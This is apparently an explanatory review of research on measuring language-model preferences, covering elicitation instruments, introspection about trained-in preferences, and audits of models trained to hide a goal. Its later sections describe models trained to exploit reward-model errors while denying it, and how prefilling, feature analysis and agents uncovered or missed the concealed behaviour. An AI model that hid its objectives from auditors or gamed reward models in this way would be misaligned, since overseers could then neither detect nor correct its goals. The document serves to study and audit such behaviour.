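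In the forum discussion of the experiment, a reader suggested that the models may not have believed an essay would save any pandas. Ackerman was sceptical, because the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the quality of the work, and because the models' written reasoning showed belief in the scenario far more often than suspicion. The effect of the harmful causes shows that the models took in the text about the outcome, but a model trained to avoid harm may write worse at the mention of bioweapons whether or not it believes in the sponsor. The written reasoning is stronger evidence of belief, to the extent that it can be trusted.

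The experiment doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. The judges reached a decision in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs, and the confidence interval includes a win rate of 53%.

The result undermines the inference that a model will work for an outcome because it ranks that outcome highly. It doesn't show that the models lack preferences in the sense of a stable tendency to choose. A model that picks gouda under every wording prefers gouda in this sense, even if promising it gouda doesn't improve its essays. Together with the donation study, the result suggests that an elicited ranking predicts behaviour best when the behaviour is itself a choice between the same options.

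### The same items through different instruments

Effort is a long way from choice. A milder test keeps the items the same and changes only how the researcher asks about them.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) compared three measures of preference across 5,144 situations and 35 configurations, each of which is a model with fixed settings and a fixed prompt format. A model rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it chose between pairs, a different response won all eight comparisons. GLM-4.7's own answer dealt with legal options, safety and regaining control.

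Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. All 17 were above 50% in each of the four collections of situations, though only ten met every criterion the researchers had set for reporting an effect.

The agreement weakened when the models wrote freely. Chetvergov and colleagues ordered ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, by how strongly each model's answers favoured them. The median correlation between the orderings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because free text must be classified by another program, and two of the programs they tried agreed on the leading value in only 31% of answers.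 No configuration produced enough scorable text to support the claim that its ratings and free answers express the same values.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compared five ways of asking models about their preferences. It started from two conflicting findings. Mazeika and colleagues had found coherent preferences, while a study of trade-offs written for AI systems found them in only 10.4% of the combinations it tested. The two studies used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell which difference explained the conflict.

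Hung therefore used five methods to test the same eight models on the same 15 outcomes, which concerned the model's own situation, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations. The first method was a forced choice. In the next two, Hung offered the model points for an option that also had a drawback, and made the drawback worse until the model stopped taking the points. In the fourth, Hung asked the model for an exchange rate between outcomes, and in the fifth, Hung asked it to predict its own choice.

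His main result is that 87.6% of the variance separating one model from another depends on the instrument. This is easily mistaken for 87.6% of all the variation in the answers, so it helps to see what goes into it. Take two models, two cheeses and two instruments, and write down how much higher each model scores gouda than brie:

| | Forced choice | Points task |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, model A | +2 | +2 |
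| Case 1, model B | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2, model A | +2 | 0 |
| Case 2, model B | 0 | +2 |

In case 1, model A likes gouda more than model B does, whichever instrument the researcher uses. In case 2, the instruments disagree about which model likes it more, and averaging them leaves no difference at all. Hung's percentage is

share = variance of the case 2 kind / (variance of the case 1 kind + variance of the case 2 kind)

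Neither term includes random variation between repeats of the same question or anything that all the models share. If every model preferred criticism to deletion, for example, the figure would not change. It covers only the differences between models, where an idiosyncratic preference would have to be, and 12.4% of that variance remains when the instrument changes.

The estimate has a high floor, because the same calculation gave 36.5% at the 95th percentile on simulated data with no instrument effect. Hung had committed in advance to claiming only the part of the estimate above this floor, which is about 51 percentage points. Removing any one model or instrument left the estimate between 77.7% and 93.4%.

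He also calculated how reliably the five instruments together rank the outcomes for a given model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability was 0.348, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.348/0.652, or 0.53. A reliability of 0.80 needs a ratio of 4, about 7.5 times as high. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of instruments, so reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments (5 × 7.5).

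There are good reasons not to apply the 87.6% to other preferences, such as those about cheeses, on which nobody has run the same analysis. Three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers to be included in the analysis. Each instrument had only one version, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of its wording. Questions about shutdown may also be unusually sensitive to phrasing, because developers have reason to train their models' answers to them.

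### Stated priorities and actual decisions

When a preference is a trade-off, a researcher can compare the trade-off a model states with the one its decisions imply. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnosis. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of a disease and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

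Suppose a model puts the probability of a disease at 30%, and missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. Ruling the disease out has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If deferring has a loss of 0.5, the model should defer. Yamin and colleagues inferred the losses that best explained many of the models' estimates and decisions. They also asked each model what losses it would use, and counted how often each set of losses led to the decision the model had made.

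| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the particular patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

All four models overstated how much worse they treat a missed disease than a false alarm. But the inferred error weights in the last column have an advantage, because they were chosen to fit the models' decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, so a rule of "always defer" would match those decisions without revealing much about how a model weighs errors. For Llama, the error weights it stated for a particular patient fit its decisions almost as well as the inferred ones.

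When the prompt included a probability of disease, even the model's own earlier estimate, the models deferred less and the inferred costs also changed substantially. Decisions are therefore another measure that is sensitive to the prompt in its own way.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares preferences from 15 choice tasks, ten established and five designed for the study, with behaviour in three games. In one game, two players each receive 10 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute. If each contributed token returned 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner (invented rates), a player who gave five tokens would lose three overall and the partner would gain four.

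A player may give little because it does not care about its partner or, if the partner copies the player's previous move, because it fails to think a round ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with decision-making habits, such as planning only a short way ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. They also told the model what rule its partner followed, so that not knowing the rule could not explain its choices.

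Most of the preferences in this study were assigned by the prompt, which gave the model one of 24 characters, such as one that cares only about its own payoff. A further condition assigned no character. The inferred preferences broadly matched the characters, though the exact weights varied between models and games. Preferences estimated from the 15 choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played the games, but preferences fitted to one game had some predictive value in the other two.

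That transfer is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about native preferences than it may seem, because the prompt described the character in every game. The model could have worked out each time what such a character would do.

### No stable preference, or several?

When two measures disagree, the model may have no stable preference and make up a new answer to each prompt. Alternatively, each measure may be detecting a different stable tendency. For example, a model might consistently choose gouda for itself, recommend cheddar to a user with guests, and deny having a favourite.

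The two readings make different predictions about repeats. If there is no preference, a second round with the same instrument, reworded, should disagree with the first about as much as a different instrument does. If there are several, each instrument should agree with itself and not with the others. The researcher can make this precise, because noise limits how far two measures can agree:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

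An instrument's reliability here is the correlation between its results in two rounds. Suppose forced choices about 50 cheeses have a reliability of 0.9 and a points task has a reliability of 0.4. Even if both measure the same preference, their correlation should be only √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6, so an observed correlation of 0.55 would be close to full agreement. If both had a reliability of 0.9, the expected correlation would be 0.9, and 0.55 would mean that they measure partly different things.

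The evidence so far suggests several tendencies. Utilities predict new choices of the same kind very well, ratings predict choices fairly well, and Hung's 87.6% excludes the noise between repeats. But repeating an identical prompt can also make a quirk of its wording look stable, and Hung's study didn't test a second wording to rule that out. There may be nothing to find on some of his outcomes, since four of the 15 showed no variance between models.

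Until someone runs the reworded rounds, the safest claim is that the model picks gouda over other cheeses in forced choices, under eight wordings. Another researcher can check that. Saying that the model prefers gouda also implies something about its advice, its effort and how it describes itself, and each of those needs its own test.

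## Training in a known preference and asking for it back

When experimenters train a preference into a model, they have an independent record to check the model's answers against, which they lack for its native preferences. In the most direct test, the experimenter picks a rule at random, trains the model on choices that follow the rule without stating it, checks that the training worked, and then asks the model to describe the rule. Researchers have run similar tests with condos, lotteries and favourite animals.

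### Macbeth's taste in condos

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of this kind in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned two finished OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, giving them extra training to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faced one kind of purchase or decision. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100. A positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute.

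To turn weights into a choice, scale each attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by its weight and add up the results. Here is an invented case with four attributes instead of five:

| | Natural light (80) | Street noise (−40) | Ceiling height (10) | Floor area (60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condo A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 − 8 + 6 + 24 = 62 |
| Condo B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 24 − 4 + 5 + 54 = 79 |

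Macbeth takes condo B. The training data held 50 choices like this for each character, 5,000 in all, and never mentioned the weights.

The next step was to check that the training had worked. Each model made 50 new choices per character, each in a separate conversation, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them:

P(the model picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅))

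Here dᵢ is the difference between the options on attribute i, as a share of that attribute's range, and wᵢ is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each option's score computed from its attributes. The learned weights correlated with the drawn ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise, since 50 choices are few for estimating five weights.

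The researchers then showed the model a pair of options and told it to report, on a scale from −100 to 100, how heavily it had weighted each attribute, without revealing its decision. They asked ten times per character, in separate conversations, and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variance in the learned weights, so they are informative but imprecise. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the best result observed in people reporting their own weights.

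These preferences belong to characters, so the model may have learned something closer to knowing how to play Macbeth than to wanting a bright condo. Its tendency to choose as Macbeth would is still stable, but it appears only when the prompt names him.

### Scoring a reported set of weights

Suppose a model has learned the four weights above exactly, and reports 60, −20, 30 and 50. To compute the correlation, subtract each column's average and multiply the differences:

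| Attribute | True weight | Minus average (27.5) | Reported weight | Minus average (30) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 80 | 52.5 | 60 | 30 | 1,575 |
| Street noise | −40 | −67.5 | −20 | −50 | 3,375 |
| Ceiling height | 10 | −17.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor area | 60 | 32.5 | 50 | 20 | 650 |

The products add up to 5,600. The squared differences add up to 8,675 for the true weights and 3,800 for the reported ones, so

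correlation = 5,600 / √(8,675 × 3,800) = 0.98

The score is nearly perfect, but it can't distinguish a model that has learned Macbeth's tastes from one that is guessing sensibly, because those tastes happen to be ordinary. Most people would want a condo with plenty of light, little noise, slightly higher ceilings and a lot of space. Weights guessed on that basis alone, say 70, −60, 20 and 80, correlate with the true weights at 0.97.

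Random weights solve the problem over many draws. Weights of −80, 40, −10 and −60, which describe a Macbeth who wants a small, dark, noisy condo, are exactly as likely as the original ones, and the same guess would score −0.97 on them. Every set of weights has an equally likely opposite with the signs reversed, so guesses made without information about the weights score zero on average.

They average out only if there are enough characters. With four attributes, a report unrelated to the weights will reach a correlation of 0.5 or more about a quarter of the time. Plunkett and colleagues compared 500 weights, so a correlation of 0.5 by chance is very unlikely.

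Even with random weights, the test needs a comparison with the untrained model, because the trained model may learn the preference only partly. If GPT-4o learned only part of Macbeth's taste, its other choices would still follow common sense, and a report based on common sense would match those choices. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put the same question to the original models and compared the answers with the weights that the trained models had learned. The correlation was 0.10 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19) and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o may have kept a little common sense after training, but far too little to explain the correlation of 0.54.

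Without these controls, agreement between a model's choices and its reports is easy to get. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in when a user pushed back. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave equally good predictions, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

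The correlation can also miss errors in sign. If the model reported 90, 30, 55 and 80, which is half of each true weight plus 50, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the reported weights would wrongly imply that Macbeth likes street noise. The number of weights with the right sign is therefore also worth counting.

### Risk, insecure code and favourite animals

Before the condo experiment, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, had asked models for a less detailed self-description. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the earlier team fine-tuned models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse using only examples of the behaviour, and the models could then describe the tendency with significant accuracy.

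Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to choose risky gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward, over smaller certain rewards. When they then asked it questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", all of its answers described the tendency correctly. A Qwen model trained to write insecure code described this behavior in 85% of its answers. A larger Gemma model learned to steer a partner into saying a secret word, and the corresponding rate was 66% when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

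A one-word tendency is much easier to guess than five weights. A model that chose between "risk" and "safety" at random would be right half the time, and Bozoukov and colleagues give no figures for the untrained models. The closest substitute is an experiment in which they applied the internal change associated with insecure code to a model answering the risk questions. Only 10–11% of the answers counted as self-aware, so an arbitrary change doesn't seem to produce the right answer. However, that experiment used Qwen rather than Gemma.

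Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, planted a preference without showing the model any relevant choices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the method. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a three-digit number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they then ask the student "What is your favorite animal?", it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

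The planted preference was much weaker without the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used during training. With that prompt, a Qwen2.5 7B student whose teacher preferred wolves named wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before the training. With no system prompt, the highest figure was 13.1%.

The result also depended on how Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights. The add-on's rank limits how complex the change can be. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

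Their results also show why the untrained model needs the same prompt as the trained one. With a ChatGPT system prompt, the wolf student named wolves in 15.5–19.9% of its answers, roughly twice the 8.9% baseline. Students trained with an empty system prompt gave almost the same figures under the ChatGPT prompt at every rank, so the increase may come from the prompt itself rather than from a weak trace of the training.

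A single question about a favourite animal also can't be used both to check that training installed the preference and to test whether the preference can be elicited. If the student was trained to prefer another animal but answers "panda", either the training failed or the question failed to elicit the preference. An experimenter could find out which with a separate measure, such as which animal the student chooses when it writes a story.

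### Learned preferences that the model can't describe

The condo experiment had such a measure, and a recent replication shows its value. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the design with Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9 between the learned and drawn weights. Only the largest learned to report those weights, and only late in training. At an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training), its learned weights correlated with the drawn ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its learned weights at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

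Someone who questioned only the early version would have concluded that the training had mostly failed. Questioning the 4B and 8B models would have been even more misleading, because their reports correlated negatively with their choices. Among the Gemma 4 models that Atkinson and colleagues tested, only the 31B model gave strong reports, and it did so without the delay. In this positive control, a plain question therefore recovers the preference from some models but not others, so a poor report from a small model is weak evidence that the preference is absent.

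How accurately a model reports a preference also seems to depend on where in the network it is stored. When Atkinson and colleagues restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3 14B, the model's reports became markedly more accurate. They suspect that the preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the network that produce words to use it. If so, the success of a positive control depends partly on how the experimenter planted the preference, and a preference the model wasn't deliberately given may be stored where it is harder to report.

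*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a different kind of failure, in which a model trained to avoid certain ingredients named fewer of them when asked than it had before training. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. The share of its dishes that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. He then asked it to list the ingredients it would use, followed by any that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. The untrained model named 0.48 of the five on average, while the trained versions named 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method.

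To answer that question, though, the model has to use the words that its training discouraged. After training, it was also much worse at naming what other cooks use. When asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, it mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes before training and for 36% or 14% afterwards. An experimenter who wants to test self-description should plant a preference that the model can describe without using words it has learned to avoid.

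### Training a model to report

Fine-tuning a model on correct reports can make its other reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues gave their models a second round of fine-tuning on correct reports for 50 of the 100 characters and tested them on the other 50. Then they swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. This is still elicitation for the tested characters, because nobody told the models those characters' weights.

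Plunkett and colleagues used the randomly drawn weights as the correct answers in this training, although the learned weights would have described the models' behaviour more accurately. They chose the drawn weights because the learned ones probably deviate from them in the direction of common sense, so training on the learned weights could have rewarded the models for reporting what most people want.

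The same practice improved reports about tastes the researchers had never trained in, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. Across 100 new characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This part of the study comes closest to testing native preferences, but the evidence is weaker because the weights are no longer random. A model that only got better at stating what people usually want would also improve. Researchers could check for this by testing whether another model's reports about Jean Valjean match the trained model's choices as well as its own reports do.

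In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known planted behaviour, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single LoRA add-on to get each version to describe its own behaviour when asked. On behaviours left out of the add-on's training, Qwen3 14B with the add-on gave a correct description 77.3% of the time, and the 0.6B model did so 37.7% of the time. Without the add-on, both were below 10%.

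The add-on also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models that had none of the behaviours from its training, the models tended to describe one of those behaviours anyway. A positive control alone wouldn't reveal this, since a method that always answered "tidal pools" would be right about the model that brings up tidal pools. The test also needs a negative control, such as a copy of the model that wasn't trained to have the preference.

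Native preferences may be harder for such an add-on. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the task in a formula:

weights of the fine-tuned model = weights of the original model + change from fine-tuning

The add-on learns to answer questions about the last term, whereas a native preference is already in the original weights. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that were present before they trained the add-on. The models described them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added later. Both models had also been trained to deny the behaviour, so timing alone does not explain the low rates.

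*The Quine Test* (2026) found a similar gap by giving one model's description of itself to a second model and checking whether the second chose like the first. Across ten models, descriptions of native preferences did not bring the second model's choices any closer to the first's on average. When an explicit policy had installed the preferences, the model's description worked almost as well as the text of the policy. That case is easier than the one with Macbeth's condos, because somebody had already put the preference into words. The study doesn't isolate why the descriptions of native preferences failed.

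Training a model to report its preferences can change those preferences. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. After any such training, the experimenter should measure the model's choices again before scoring its reports.

### Does the model look inward or work it out?

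An accurate report doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model might draw on the internal process that drives its choices, or it might imagine being offered a small bright condo and a large dark one, work out which it would take, and infer that light matters. Asking for the report in a separate conversation prevents the model from rereading its earlier choices, but it could still imagine new ones.

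This objection first arose over *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, models learned to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers better than other models trained on the same data could. A model could do this by computing its answer and then identifying the property. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that such a model uses information unavailable to an outsider who has only the prompt. But they argue that the model need not represent its own processing, and they require such a representation for introspection in the strong sense.

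The objection has less force against the condo experiment. Each prompt shows one pair of condos, and the model could learn very little about five weights from knowing which of the two it would pick. It would have to imagine many more pairs, or use how strongly it leans towards one condo. The early checkpoint of Qwen3 32B is also harder to explain on this account. It chose well, so it already had the behaviour to imagine, yet its reports were poor. However, the ability to imagine choices and draw conclusions from them could develop later.

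Another possibility is that the training teaches the choice and the description separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing. Training on examples of risky choices might make a model take more risks and, independently, make it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. The description would then be true without depending on the tendency it describes. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector to a model's activations reproduced nearly all of the self-descriptions in their experiments. A vector that represents risk could plausibly produce both the risky choices and the word "risk". It is harder to see how one vector could produce 500 unrelated weights, but Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their training, too, may have instilled accurate reports as a side effect.

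Training a model to report its internal states doesn't remove this worry. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that supervised training on correct reports of internal states leads to causal bypassing. The model's reports may therefore improve without becoming more closely connected to the states they describe.

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network for a connection between choosing and reporting. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on the choices of one new character, then estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones (1 would mean identical patterns). This suggests that accurate reports rely on some of the same parts as the choices. But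 every accurate model was built on the late checkpoint of Qwen3 32B and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint, so the difference could come from something else that changed between the checkpoints.

All of this matters for whether models introspect, but much less for whether a question can recover a preference. An experimenter who fits a logistic regression also infers the preference from behaviour, and the result is still considered valid. If a model does something similar internally and reports the right weights, the preference has still been recovered. How the model arrives at its report matters more when there are no choices to check the report against. Morris and Plunkett argue that a stored self-description may fail in unfamiliar situations, while a report that depends on the decision process itself is more likely to stay accurate. For instance, if later training changed Macbeth's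 weight for natural light from 80 to −80, a model relying on a stored description might still report 80 while choosing the darker condo.

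## Recovering a preference the model has been trained to deny

In the condo experiment, asking GPT-4o directly recovered much of what it had learned about Macbeth's tastes, because nothing in its training discouraged an accurate answer. To conceal a preference, the experimenter trains the model to deny it, so asking directly no longer works.

The experimenter first trains the model to have the preference, using either examples of the model acting on it or documents that describe it. The experimenter then looks for questions that get the model to admit the preference, replaces each admission with an answer that doesn't reveal the preference, and trains the model on the replacements.

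The finished model has to pass two checks. If the preference is for gouda, the model should still choose gouda in ordinary conversations, and it should deny having a favourite when asked. If it no longer chooses gouda, the second stage has removed the preference rather than hidden it. If it passes both checks, the test is whether an investigator who hasn't been told about the preference can identify it. This is harder than rating five attributes of a condo, because the investigator isn't told that the preference is about cheese.

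### A preference for whatever gets high ratings

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a preference for whatever it believes reward models rate highly. A reward model scores answers by imitating human ratings.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate or marking down advice to see a doctor. They trained Haiku on made-up documents, including paper abstracts and company memos, that presented these errors as established facts. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and removed every example where the other five applied.

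The five held-out errors show whether the model learned a preference or just 47 habits. One of them is that reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Haiku's training data described this error, but no training example rewarded Haiku for writing such a verse. After the training, Haiku exploited these five errors much more often, which suggests that the habits have a common cause.

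Another test placed an invented news article about a new error, such as a preference for code blocks, among several unrelated articles. When the researchers asked about one of the unrelated articles, the model sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer. It did this less when the invented article attributed the same kind of taste to other groups, such as mathematicians. Greater suggestibility alone would not explain this difference, because it would have led the model to follow any taste it had just read about.

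At first, the model sometimes admitted what it was doing, so Marks and colleagues made one of the 52 errors a penalty for any mention of flaws in reward models. They also added hostile questioning to the training.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B and published the result. They held out 5 of 51 errors, presumably not counting the one about concealment, and compared two ways of training on the rest. The model trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to favour the higher-scoring one, also exploited the held-out errors. A model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise to them. Trying to plant a preference by imitation may therefore produce only a set of habits, with no underlying preference for an investigator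 to find.

### Four teams and one hidden preference

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, in which about 1 in 10,000 of the 4.5 million pretraining texts was a made-up document about reward models. The fourth could only send the model messages. To succeed, a team had to attribute the self-referential verses to the model's exploitation of reward models and identify more than 90% of the errors.

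| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and data | a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights and data | starting the model's answers for it, then a sparse autoencoder | 31 |
| 3 | weights (unused) and data, no sparse autoencoders | starting the model's answers for it, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | messages only | nothing | over 70 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most. A researcher in Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and went through nearly 200 of the most active features, one of which led to the made-up documents.

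In this apparent success for reading a model's internals, Team 1 may have found a suspicious document rather than a preference. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning, and one of the made-up documents came up in 20th place. That search didn't involve the audited model. The autoencoder did have an advantage with examples of the behaviour. A recipe in which the model had included chocolate activated a relevant feature, while semantic searches using such examples usually failed.

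Team 4 named fewer than 15% of the behaviours, which shows that the concealment was good enough to make the task hard. Messages alone could still have revealed the answer, but the team would have had to know about the fictional Oxford study that had catalogued the errors. When someone asked about that study, the model described it and listed all 52 errors.

Team 3 learned of the study by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. The concealment training had included prefilling attacks, but with one opening, 11% of the continuations still mentioned reward models or the training that uses them, and 16% described a specific behaviour. After the game, the researchers tried two techniques that the training had not covered. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of conversations,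 and having it continue a text about the assistant did so in 11.4%.

Neither technique worked on the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, where both rates fell to nearly zero after concealment training. The model also almost never confessed to an automated questioner, even when the questioner had been given the secret. The same preference can therefore be easy or hard to recover depending on how thoroughly the experimenter trained the model to deny it, and the success rate for one concealed preference poorly predicts the rate for another.

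The replicated model's activations revealed more. One feature responded when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, when it recommended a film, and when it read the made-up documents. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical content. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an investigator uncover the hidden preference.

Shenoy and colleagues tried their introspection adapter, an add-on that gets a model to describe its own behaviour, on the same replica. With the adapter, the model's self-descriptions included 16 of the 52 errors, compared with 2 without it, but they never included the aim of scoring well with reward models. An investigator would still have had to work out what the listed errors, such as those involving chocolate and film recommendations, had in common.

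### AuditBench and its 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares techniques on 14 secret behaviours, each planted in a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Some are close to preferences, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions or a strong concern for animal welfare. Others are habits, such as inventing citations on AI safety.

Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had turned up. To train the models to conceal the behaviour, an automated questioner extracted confessions and another model rewrote them. Half of the models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other half were also penalised for the original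 confessions.

The researchers then measured the strength of each behaviour as the share of 50 test scenarios in which a judge model gave the response at least 5 out of 10 for showing it. All 56 models scored higher than the untrained Llama, even after the concealment training. To measure confessions, the researchers used 50 questions and openings that had not appeared in training. Concealment training made confessions much rarer, especially when it penalised them. Models that had learned from documents still confessed more than those that had learned from conversations, perhaps because the documents had explicitly described the behaviour.

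The strength check is worth repeating on any copy. Smaller versions based on Qwen3 14B also exist. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first filtered these by how clearly they showed the intended behaviour, which left seven.

The investigator in AuditBench was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten predictions at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs per model for each tool.

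| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| a helper model writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| a helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| a helper model writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| the same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| summaries from Petri, a program that runs test conversations | 30.9% |
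| changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models, which the averages don't show. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because continuing a text resembles their training. On models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, the tools succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on average, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

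Some of these successes involved preferences that were already visible in ordinary conversation. Plain chat was enough to identify the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and flattery was visible in ordinary answers. Concealment training stops a model from talking about its preference, but the preference still affects its choices. An investigator who thinks to test cheeses can detect a preference for gouda by having the model choose between them.

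Allowing the agent ten predictions is also generous. Someone with the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them and be right 71% of the time without looking at the model. The agent had no such list, but reports of its success rate should always include the number of guesses. These scores include no negative control, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

### When a good tool doesn't help the investigator

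Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce accurate evidence and still not help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that agents leave tools unused. They never tried having the model continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where they could. Agents that had to use this technique on their own succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that it reliably brings out with a helper.

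Tools can also distract agents. With Petri's summaries, agents found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60, because they followed up on Petri's findings and explored less. Models steered towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and agents followed these false leads.

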